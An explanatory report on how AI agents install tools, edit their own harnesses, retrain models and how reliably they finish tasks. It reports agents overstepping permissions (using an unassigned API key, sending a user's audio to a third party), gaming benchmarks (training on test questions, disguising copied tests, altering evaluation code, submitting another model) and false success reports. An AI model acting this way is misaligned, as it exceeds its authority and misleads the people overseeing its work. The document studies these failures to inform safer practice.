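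The agent can delete its refund script after finishing the task, or save it in a skill folder so that later sessions can use it. OpenAI says that a skill created in the Codex app also works in Codex's other versions, and that a developer can add it to the project's shared files for the whole team. ClawHub's *Agent Skills* shows that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people reach through messaging apps, can install a published skill with a single command. Adding an MCP server to Codex's settings file also makes the server's tools available in later sessions.

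Installing a tool is a reconfiguration and needs more care than using one once. The refund script may be good enough for today's check even if it covers only English messages. But six months later, after the shop has started selling in France, a colleague's agent might find the script under the name "check refund routing" and rely on it. The colleague didn't hear the original conversation and may not know that an agent wrote the script.

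In speech, a request to use a tool once is easy to confuse with a request to install it. "Use the refund checker" could refer to the current change or to every change from now on. An agent that isn't sure should use the tool once and ask before it installs anything, because it can install the tool later.

### The voice message that OpenClaw had no tool for

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, OpenClaw's creator, the programmer Peter Steinberger, describes how an agent put together an ability it lacked. He built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour. It passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent the answer back. Over the next few hours he added support for images, but not for sound.

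On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger was in a hurry and sent a voice message with a question about a restaurant. He had forgotten that the program couldn't handle one. The typing indicator appeared, and then came an answer. When he asked how this had worked, the agent explained its steps:

1. The message contained only a file without an extension, so the agent read the first bytes of the file and identified the audio format as Opus.
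2. It converted the audio with ffmpeg, a common program for this purpose.
3. It wanted to transcribe the audio with Whisper, but the computer didn't have it.
4. It found a key for OpenAI's services and used curl, a program for sending data over the internet, to send the audio to OpenAI for transcription.

Steinberger was delighted by "so much creative problem solving". Nobody had written a tool or a skill for voice messages, so the agent combined general programs. He adds that its choice would have been sensible even if the missing program had been available, because running Whisper locally would have meant downloading a model, which would have been too slow. The details come from Steinberger's memory of the agent's explanation, and a model's account of its actions can be wrong. But he got an answer to a spoken question, so something must have transcribed it.

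In the last step, the agent also used a key that Steinberger had not told it to use, and sent his voice to another company without his agreement. A key lets its holder use an account and run up charges on it. Steinberger evidently didn't mind, and he would quite likely have said yes if asked, since he wanted an answer and the cost would have been tiny. The same behaviour would be alarming if the recording had been a confidential call, or if the key had belonged to an employer who had provided it for something else.

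The skill and the overreach are hard to separate here because both came from the agent treating whatever it found on the computer as available for the task. The shop's agent could likewise use a deployment key it found while looking for a way to run the tests. Leaving out a deployment tool isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent that can run commands, reach the network and read a key already has most of what it needs to deploy.

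OpenClaw later made transcription a regular feature. According to OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2026), the program first looks for speech recognisers on the user's computer, then tries Google's Gemini program, and then uses any keys it has for OpenAI and three other providers. This is close to what the agent improvised, but a user can now read the order in advance, change it or switch it off. Another setting, off by default, sends the transcript back to the chat before the agent starts on it. The documentation doesn't mention waiting for the user's reply, so the agent could still act on a misheard instruction.

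### Agents that edit their own harness

Steinberger gave the OpenClaw agent access to its own source code and documentation, along with information about its harness and model. A user who dislikes something about the program can ask the agent to change it, and the agent edits its own software. "People talk about self-modifying software, I just built it," Steinberger says. He hadn't planned self-modification as a feature. While building OpenClaw, mostly with Codex, he would ask the agent which tools it could see and what error it was getting, then tell it to read the source code and find the problem.

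Many people who had never programmed used the agent to propose changes to OpenClaw. Steinberger welcomed their enthusiasm but admits that the quality of the changes often showed their inexperience. He gives no measurements of whether the self-edits improved the agent.

The idea of a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code goes back to the Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this theoretical program, which rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will do better. A typical coding agent can't produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it began with a single agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. An agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which the system tests on coding problems. The system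 keeps an archive of versions and can develop several of them further, so a change that doesn't improve results immediately can still lead to later improvements.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the published results, which come from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 20% of a selection of these problems to solving 50%. SICA, another agent that edits its own code, went from 17% to 53% on a different selection. Among newer systems, one by Wang and colleagues solved 56.7% of a set of 60 problems, and one by Liu and colleagues, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 78.3% of a set with the same name.

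The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is large, and it came from changes to the harness rather than to the model's weights. But its first agent was very basic, so some of the improvement may come from adding features that a good human-built harness already has. A developer who starts with Codex or Claude Code would probably gain less. The figures can't be used to rank systems by how well they improve themselves, because the models and the selections of problems differ. On a set of 60 problems, each one changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. When a system picks the best of many versions by test score, the winner's score is usually partly luck, and that version may do worse on new problems.

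One remedy is to keep some tests out of the search. AIDE², a system that modifies itself, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for a version to be selected for fitting the visible tests. The shop's two-phrase refund rule, which passed because it contained the test's words, is a small example of this overfitting.

### When the program edits the editor

If the shop's agent breaks the support bot, it can still repair it, but if it breaks its own harness, it may be unable to fix the damage. A misplaced bracket in the code that carries out tool calls could stop the agent from reading files, running tests or undoing the edit. Saved copies don't help if the program that restores them is broken.

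How likely an agent is to break itself depends on what it edits. Gödel Agent, an earlier system, replaces parts of its program while it is running, so a bad change can take effect in the loop that would have to fix it. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates new versions and keeps an archive, so if a new version can't start, the earlier ones are still available. Other agents load their code only when they start. If such an agent edits its files and then reports that everything still works, it may be describing the old version in memory, and any fault will appear after the next restart.

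Less obvious faults can do more damage because the agent keeps working. Suppose it shortens the code that summarises long conversations, and the new summaries leave out more of the developer's conditions. Short tests would still pass, but every long task would become less reliable, including the agent's next attempt to improve itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes edits in such systems as persistent and heritable, and harmful edits can pass to later versions as easily as useful ones.

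An agent might also edit the code used to evaluate it. If the test runner is part of the harness, changing it to skip failing tests will look like an improvement. Removing the code that blocks commands or requests approval may also look like an improvement, since the agent could finish more tasks without it.

It is safest to have the agent edit a copy of itself. A separate program that the agent can't change starts the copy, tests it, and switches to it only if it passes. The tests include some that the agent hasn't seen, and the program keeps the old version ready. A careful company would deploy a new support bot in roughly the same way, but the precautions matter more here because the agent that made the mistake may be unable to correct it.

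## How agents change the model behind a system

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores by changing the software around its model, while the model's weights stayed the same. Most requests to "change the model" also alter settings rather than weights. When a developer asks an agent to make a support bot cheaper or friendlier, the agent normally switches to a different model, lowers the reasoning level or adds a paragraph of instructions, and hardly ever starts a training run.

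The table lists the possible changes from shallowest to deepest. Deeper changes take longer and cost more, and fewer people have the access to make them.

| Change | What it alters | Who can make it | Main cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model or reasoning level | One setting | Anyone who may edit the settings | A different price per answer | Restore the old value |
| Routing | A rule that picks a model for each message | The application's developers | Building test sets, perhaps an extra model call per message | Remove the rule |
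| Standing instructions or memory | Text the model receives with each request | Anyone who can edit the text, sometimes the agent | More tokens per request | Restore the old text |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Whoever holds the weights, or a training service's customer | Hours on one GPU for a small model | Detach the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | The same people, with more memory | More GPU memory and a full copy of the model | Return to the saved original |

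All five need the same basic test, which compares answers before and after the change. Training needs a broader comparison than a routing rule does, because it can affect answers that nobody meant to change.

### Another model or reasoning level

A reasoning level controls roughly how much a model works through a problem before it answers, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes a slider that sets model and level together, though users can also choose each separately. Administrators of a company account can set the default model, level and speed for their colleagues. The default doesn't apply to ordinary chats or give anyone access to a model their role excludes. An instruction like "Put us on the smaller model" could therefore refer to one session, one person's settings or the whole company's default.

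OpenAI's Ultrafast mode returns answers from the same model sooner, but it uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate on the plan that includes it.

A higher reasoning level doesn't always give better results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on training small language models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium effort and 17.2% at high effort, although it used almost twice as many tokens at high effort. Rank and colleagues suspect that the score fell because the harness had to summarise the longer history more often. GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 13.8% to 17.8% at high effort and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Scores also varied between repeated runs, so a company has to try both levels on its own work to find out which suits it.

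### The shop's request as a routing change

The shop's developer wants a new default model with an exception, so the request is a routing change. OpenAI suggests that companies building voice agents divide work in a similar way, using a model like Luna for high-volume tasks such as order updates and one like Astra for complex customer issues.

The agent's current rule looks for "refund" or "money back" and misses "you charged me twice". The agent could instead have a small model label each message's topic. This would handle new wording better, but it adds a model call and can also make mistakes. The rule should run on every message, because a conversation that starts with "Where is my parcel?" may turn into a refund request three messages later. When the conversation moves to the large model, that model also needs the earlier messages.

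Sending a routine question to the large model wastes a cent or two, but sending a refund request to the small one may lose the shop a customer. When it is unclear which model a request needs, the rule should send it to the large one.

To test the change, the agent needs one set of past conversations for each route, say 200 routine ones and 100 about refunds. Someone who handles refunds should label them. If the agent collected them by searching for its own two phrases, the test would have the same gap as the rule. Suppose the new rule gives these results:

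| Test set | Sent to the large model | Sent to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 refund conversations | 94 | 6 |
| 200 routine conversations | 6 | 194 |

Suppose also that the bot handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 8% of them are about refunds. Each conversation costs 2 cents with the large model and 0.2 cents with the small one. Sending most conversations to the small model cuts the daily cost from $200 to about $38.50. But 48 of the 800 daily refund conversations now go to the small model too, and people are less likely to dismiss that number than "94% correct".

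The agent then runs the 200 routine conversations through the old and new set-ups, and people grade the answers without knowing which set-up produced them. Suppose the old set-up gets 190 right and the new one 182. The comparison depends on the 20 conversations that only one set-up got right, 14 by the old and 6 by the new. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 12% of the time. With 1,000 conversations and the same proportions, the split would be 70 to 30, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

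Refund answers should hardly change, since the same large model writes nearly all of them. If the 94 correctly routed conversations get worse, the agent has probably changed something else by accident, such as the instructions. Someone can read all six conversations that went to the small model.

After the tests, the developer still has to decide whether saving about $160 a day is worth four more wrong answers per hundred routine conversations.

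### Standing instructions and memory

Standing instructions are text that the harness adds to every request, such as the bot's tone and the shop's refund policy. Memory works in much the same way, but consists of notes saved from earlier conversations, often by the agent itself. Both are configuration and can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights.

Switching to a smaller model often also requires new instructions. "Use your judgement about late deliveries" may be enough for the large model, while the small one might need a list of cases. Longer instructions add to the cost of every reply. For a bot that writes 50,000 replies a day, an extra 500 tokens of instructions adds 25 million input tokens a day, although providers often charge less for repeated text.

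Restoring an old instruction file takes seconds, but it doesn't remove any notes the agent saved to memory while a bad instruction was in force. Someone has to remove those separately. It makes sense to rerun both test sets after any edit. For example, an instruction to "always explain how customers can get their money back" may improve the refund answers but also lead the bot to offer refunds to people who only asked where their parcel was.

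Changing only the prompt can improve a model's results considerably. Rank and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models averaged 7.5% on seven benchmarks, and 18.1% when the prompt had a plainer format and a few worked examples. Models trained by the best agent, which had ten hours for each, averaged 23.2%, so prompting alone gave about two thirds of that gain. The shop's models already follow instructions and would gain less from examples, but it still seems wise to try a better prompt before training.

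### What an adapter adds

An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model to change its behaviour without altering the original weights. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. *Stylized Text-to-Motion Generation via Hypernetwork-Driven Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), a paper on animating human figures, sets out the standard calculation, which is the same for language models:

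W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The scaling factor α sets the strength of the change; the product BA is multiplied by α/r, so it doubles when α = 32 and r = 16.

A rank of 1 makes it easy to see what "low-rank" means. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3), then BA is

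| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six numbers determine all nine, but every row must be a multiple of A, so the adapter can make only certain kinds of change. A higher rank allows more kinds.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4,096 × 16 weights in B and 16 × 4,096 in A, so the developer trains only 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many.

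For the shop, training an adapter on a few thousand good past replies might teach the small model the company's tone and the usual structure of an answer. A refund deadline is better kept in the instructions, because it may change next month and correcting a line of instructions is much easier than retraining.

If the adapter is a separate file, the shop can remove it or use it on only one route. The shop can also add BA into W so that the model runs as fast as it did without the adapter, but it should then keep a copy of the original W. An adapter on the small model affects every message that model answers, so the test needs to include topics that weren't in the training data.

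Access to the weights is often the main obstacle. Anyone with the hardware can train an adapter for a model whose weights are public. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to run the hardware for customers who want to train open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. If the shop's small model is closed, only the company that runs it can change its weights, so the shop is limited to the training that company offers.

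### From a description to an adapter

Ordinary adapter training needs example answers, but some systems can produce an adapter from a sentence describing the task. They use a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes an early version called Hypter, which generates adapters for a language model. The language model's weights stay frozen while the hypernetwork trains.

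Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for low-rank adapters. *PRISP* (2026) summarises it in one line:

{(Aˡ, Bˡ)} = H_ψ(t), for layers l = 1 to L

Here t is the description, H is the hypernetwork and ψ is its weights. For example, t might be "Answer questions about deliveries in two friendly sentences." One pass through the hypernetwork then gives the matrices A and B for each of the L layers it adapts. Developers do the compute-intensive training once, when they build the hypernetwork, so a new task needs no training of its own.

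According to *vSFT* (2026), a system like this lets people store and edit adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. To make the delivery answers longer, the shop would change "two" to "four" and generate a new adapter.

Researchers have since used other kinds of input. Doc-to-LoRA, listed in *MoEGen* (2026), converts a document into an adapter so that the model doesn't need the text in its prompt. *MoEGen* itself generates a different adapter for each input, and other systems convert code repositories or agents' skills into adapters. *vSFT* comes closest to changing a model by telling it what is wrong. The agent repeatedly updates its weights while it works, in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback (meaning feedback in words, not necessarily speech).

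The main result so far is that a description can replace a training run, but the description has to contain the necessary information. "Handle refunds the way our best staff do" leaves out what those people do, which their past conversations would show. The adapter also works only with the model the hypernetwork was built for. A hypernetwork outputs an adapter for any description, even one unlike every task it was trained on, so a fluent description doesn't mean the weights are good, and nobody can check the weights in A and B by reading them.

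A developer can instead put the same description in the prompt, which uses some tokens but works with any model and is easy to inspect. The prompt is probably better for a single sentence about deliveries. Generated adapters look more useful for long documents, or when a company needs hundreds of variants.

### How an agent runs a training job

Full fine-tuning uses the same training procedure as an adapter but can adjust every weight. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions x with good answers, whose tokens are y₁ to yₙ. Training lowers this loss:

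L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token of the good answer, given the question and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The model gradually becomes more likely to write answers like the examples.

PostTrainBench has agents do this without help. Each agent gets one of four base models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights and has to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. It has internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, but is given no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the test questions or handing in a different model.

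In one job that Rank and colleagues describe in detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a collection of coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that contained function names from the test.

For its first attempt, the agent chose to train a LoRA adapter with two passes through 203,178 examples. The run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The agent could have avoided this by using the training speed in the first few minutes to estimate that the whole run would take about 15 hours.

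With less than four hours left, the agent cut the training to one pass over 20,000 examples. The training finished, but the evaluation crashed because a settings file was missing. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final run on 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees. The total was about $30 including the GPU, which Rank and colleagues assume costs $2.50 to $3 an hour.

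The shop's agent would follow the same steps, using past conversations as data. It would have to set some of them aside for evaluation instead of training on them, and it would have no ready-made score like HumanEval's.

All the agents mainly used supervised fine-tuning, and when they retried, they usually changed the data and settings rather than the method. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, as an additional stage that rewarded correct answers. The agents differed more in whether they trained adapters or all the weights. GPT-5.3 Codex used adapters on nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two thirds of the time.

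### How well agents train models

PostTrainBench combines the seven benchmarks into one score. Each has a weight proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the version that the base model's own developers trained to follow instructions. A competition mathematics test called AIME therefore counts about three times as much as BFCL, a test of tool calls, on which official training brings much larger gains.

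In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%, while the official models averaged 51.1%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives later scores on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which appeared in July.

| Model running the agent | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | Gao and colleagues' test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | Official results |
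| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | Official results |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5% | Gao and colleagues' test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | Official results |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | Gao and colleagues' test |
| No training (base models) | 7.5% | Reference |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% | Reference |

Gao and colleagues used a weaker GPU, but gave the agents extra guidance and downloaded suitable data for them in advance. These differences seem to have roughly cancelled out for GPT-5.5, whose official score is 27.2%.

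Opus 4.8 closed about 60% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. The rest may be harder to close. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format, which simple training can fix. They thought getting near 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation (training on a stronger model's answers).

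Distillation, in which a larger model serves as a teacher, has already helped. DeepSeek's agent used it in 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow distillation from a model that runs locally, but Gao and colleagues note that it may raise scores through a relatively simple strategy.

Agents can already train models that beat the official versions on narrow targets. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark where Google's own version scored 67%. But Google wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent optimized only for tool calls. The same trade-off applies to a small model that the shop trains only on refund conversations.

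Gao and colleagues sampled 100 runs with the standard guidance and found that 23 produced a model that didn't stop properly at the end of an answer, 22 used too little data, and 4 submitted no final model. In another 100 runs with extra written instructions about such mistakes, these numbers fell to 14, 3 and 0. Many training attempts bring no improvement even when the software works. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's attempts led to an improvement, compared with 49% of DeepSeek's.

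Agents can also learn to train models better. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion weights on records of training jobs that stronger models had completed successfully, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. In these tests it trained smaller models, and it has not yet trained its own successor.

### Higher scores by forbidden means

Some agents raised a model's score without improving the model. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times in the training data. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA". Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one base model and submitted the official instruction-tuned version instead. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Codex agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its scores.

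Opus 4.6 copied test questions into its training data. In one case, it kept the problems identical but added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to hide the copying. A language model that checked the runs for cheating flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, though Rank and colleagues warn that it can make mistakes. A flagged run receives the untrained model's score.

Not every case looks deliberate. The public BFCL data has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it.

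The same model also broke a rule it had earlier acknowledged. The agents had a key for OpenAI's services, which they were allowed to use only for evaluation. Two and a half hours into one job, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it couldn't use the key to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it used the key to do so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. The shop's condition about the tests could drop out in the same way during a long session.

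Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, since the top scorer cheated the most. Their results make this less clear, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored second and had no flags for cheating. Whatever the cause, the shop should hide the final test conversations from the agent, as it should with agents that edit themselves.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

PostTrainBench agents start from a finished base model. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent improves the program that trains a small language model from scratch. The blogger kenhuangus describes a setup with about 630 lines of code and one GPU. A person writes the goals and advice in a file called program.md. The agent edits the training program, train.py, runs it for five minutes, checks the result, and then tries another change.

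The result is a single number, validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it didn't train on. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct byte a probability of one half scores 1, and one that gives it a quarter scores 2. Training time is fixed at five minutes, so the agent can't improve the number just by training for longer.

Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Such a low rate is acceptable when a failed experiment takes five minutes and affects no one. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

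As with self-editing agents, part of the success is probably luck. Some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and adlrocha quotes Karpathy as calling them "fragile". The speed-up on a larger model is better evidence that the changes help, since luck on the small model would be unlikely to carry over. But it is evidence for the 20 changes together, not for each one.

Inventing a new training method is harder than tuning an existing program. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars of GPU time. This early version of the test uses only one human invention, so a different invention might give a quite different figure.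 The shop would not need new methods, since training a support bot is closer to the routine work that agents already do fairly well.

### Training by voice

None of these studies involves directing a training job by voice. Epoch AI notes that PostTrainBench permits no human interaction, and a person steers autoresearch through a written file. Codex accepts spoken requests, so a developer could say, "Train the small model on our refund chats." But the published scores come from agents given an exact goal, a time limit and written rules. The spoken request sets no time limit and doesn't specify which chats the agent may use, how much it may spend or what counts as a better answer.

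An agent should ask about these points before it starts, because correcting a model late takes more work than correcting a settings file. If the developer remembers after six hours that the chats from before March follow an old refund policy, the agent can't simply delete those chats from the weights. It has to go back to the saved original and train again without them.

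## How reliably agents finish what they are asked to do

An agent usually ends a task with a short report, whether it edited a settings file or trained a model for nine hours. The shop's developer might hear, "The support bot is on the smaller model, refunds still go to the large one, and all the tests pass." The agent can be wrong about any of this, and even if the report is accurate, customers asking for refunds can be getting worse answers than before.

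### What "done" has to cover

Xu and colleagues describe agency closure, the path from an authorised action to a checked result. It involves four claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What it means at the shop | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the right action | It requested the deployment only after the tests passed | The record of tool calls |
| The action ran | The deployment command finished without an error | The command's output |
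| The intended state resulted | Every live server uses the new settings | Settings read back from each server |
| The person's goal was met | Routine answers cost less and refund answers are as good as before | Graded conversations and the bill |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. For example, the deployment command may finish without an error but update only two of three servers. The intended state can also come about without the agent, such as when a colleague has already switched the model.

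Xu and colleagues stress that a model's statement that an action succeeded cannot replace observing the result. After deploying, the shop's agent should therefore read the settings back from the live servers, send a few customer messages through the live bot, and check the log to see which model answered. Ideally, someone else should write those messages, since the agent's own may miss the same cases as its refund rule.

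Live services also fail in ways that simulated tools often leave out. Suppose the deployment command times out. The deployment may have failed, or it may have worked and only the confirmation got lost. Repeating a command that just installs the same settings does little harm, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. The agent has to check the current state before deciding whether to try again.

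If the state is wrong, the agent can try again, undo the change, or compensate for effects it can't undo. At the shop, compensation might mean writing to customers who received a wrong answer about a refund. Xu and colleagues identify three points at which a system can contain an error: before it sends the action, after it observes the result, and before it tells the user that everything worked. A check at the last point is too late to prevent the damage, but it prevents a false report, so the developer can start the repair immediately.

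They also want evaluations to reward agents for correctly not acting. If one test keeps failing and the agent leaves the old version running, it has followed the developer's instruction, but an evaluation that counts only completed deployments would mark this as a failure.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right is

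0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or 36.6%. With 99.9% per step it would be 90.5%, and with 95% only 0.6%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent of each other and that the agent never repairs one. Neither assumption is realistic.

Errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks. Clustering raises that rate. Suppose the agent misunderstands the task in one run out of ten, gets 10% of the steps wrong in those runs, and makes no errors in the rest. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but about 90% of its runs succeed. Spreading errors unusually evenly would lower the rate. If every run contained exactly one error, the agent would again get 99% of steps right but would never succeed. Real agents are probably much closer to the clustered case.

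Agents also succeed more often when they repair their errors. If the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the 100-step task succeeds 90.5% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. To repair an error, an agent needs some sign that it has happened, such as a failing test, and must be able to undo the step.

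The calculation also assumes that step 90 is no harder than step 10. If the harness has summarised the conversation before step 90 and dropped a condition, the error rate goes up, and the chance of finishing the task can fall below 36.6%.

### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent every week needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly. Pass^k is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass^k is simply pᵏ. Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run the task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

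pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average the result over all tasks.

Suppose the shop tries its request eight times on fresh copies of the software, and the agent succeeds six times. Pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^4 is 15/70, or 21.4%.

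Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 31.6%. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of eight runs raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The counting formula avoids this bias, but its estimate is still imprecise with so few runs. Six successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%, which corresponds to a pass^4 between about 3% and 74%.

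Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include a success. Pass@k is useful when somebody can check every attempt and discard the bad ones. Pass^k is more useful for a step such as deployment, where each failure has consequences.

### Voice agents on repeated runs

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently voice agents perform when they repeat a task. Simulated callers phoned a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a health service and a logistics company. In a sixth setting, the agent had to guide a pedestrian through a city by voice. The team ran each of 144 scenarios five times per system, and repeated the walking scenarios with clean audio, for 3,825 conversations in all. To pass, an agent usually had to reach the right end state and either take the expected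 actions or say the right thing. The walking scenarios required a reasonably direct route.

| System | Right end state | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 77.9% | 49.0% | about 26% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 61.9% | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 72.6% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 40.5% | 18.8% | 5.6% |

A fifth system, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, passed about 1% of the time. The results don't cover GPT-Live-1 or Grok Voice 3.0, which would probably do better.

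The best system succeeded in all five attempts (pass^5) on only 15.4% of scenarios. That is still far more than the 2.8% expected if every attempt had an independent 49% chance of success, because the failures concentrate on particular scenarios. An agent that always succeeds on one task and never on another has a 50% success rate on single attempts (pass@1) and the same pass^5. An agent with an even chance on both tasks has the same pass@1 but a pass^5 of only 3%. A company would much rather have the first agent, since the company can find out which requests fail and give them to a person.

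However, each scenario kept the same synthetic voice every time, so some of this clustering may come from voices that a system recognizes poorly. Background noise and telephone quality also made speech hard to recognize, and the agents misheard about one in six of the account details callers gave to prove their identity.

On the five phone lines, agents reached the right end state about 25 percentage points more often than they passed. The end state alone can be misleading. On four of the lines, Nova 2 Sonic reached the right state in 34–42% of conversations, mostly without making adequate tool calls, because the correct response was often to change nothing. Similarly, a test of the shop's request that only checked for early deployments would pass an agent that did no work.

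False reports of success can be hard to spot in a transcript. In one walking scenario, Grok guided a pedestrian to the first of two places they needed to visit, but never to the second. The call ended with the pedestrian believing they had arrived, and only the simulated map showed that they had not.

An agent's success rate at the shop could be very different from these percentages. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20% of the time at the bank and 67% on the travel platform. In a separate experiment, its pass rate ranged from 27% to 58% depending on which language model played the caller. The ranking of systems hardly changed from one phone line to another, so the results are more useful for choosing which system to try first than for predicting how well it will do.

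### How bad the failures are

Repeating a task measures how consistent an agent is. Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Princeton researchers define in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), drawing on fields such as safety-critical engineering. The others are robustness, which is how well an agent copes when conditions change; predictability, which is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail; and safety, which depends on how severe its failures are. The researchers warn that making an agent more capable doesn't automatically make it more reliable, so reliability needs separate tests.

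Two agents that each complete 90% of the shop's requests would have the same pass@1, but they could handle the other 10% very differently. One might stop and ask for help, while the other deploys a broken refund rule and reports success.

*Inquesto Score* (Baali and Raj, 2026) measures success as a single percentage that accounts for the severity of failures. It sorts failures into five levels, from cosmetic to critical. A call counts as a success only if the agent achieves the caller's goal with no failure at level three or above. Losing a correction the caller made is level three. Level four includes "promised, not done", where the conversation reads like a success but the agent never called the tool it needed, such as when it announces a refund but never issues it. The protocol detects these failures by comparing a language model's reading of the transcript with the record of tool calls.

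Baali and Raj used the protocol to test 13 versions of one billing agent, with 306 simulated calls each. Scores ranged from 6% to 45%. The best version used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and waited 1.1 seconds after the caller stopped speaking before treating the turn as finished. With a wait of 0.4 seconds, the same model scored 24%, because it interrupted callers and acted on half-finished requests.

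A third of the failed calls failed only on timing, usually because the agent took more than three seconds to reply or replied while the caller was talking. Someone who read only the transcripts would have passed those calls and scored the agents 24 points higher on average.

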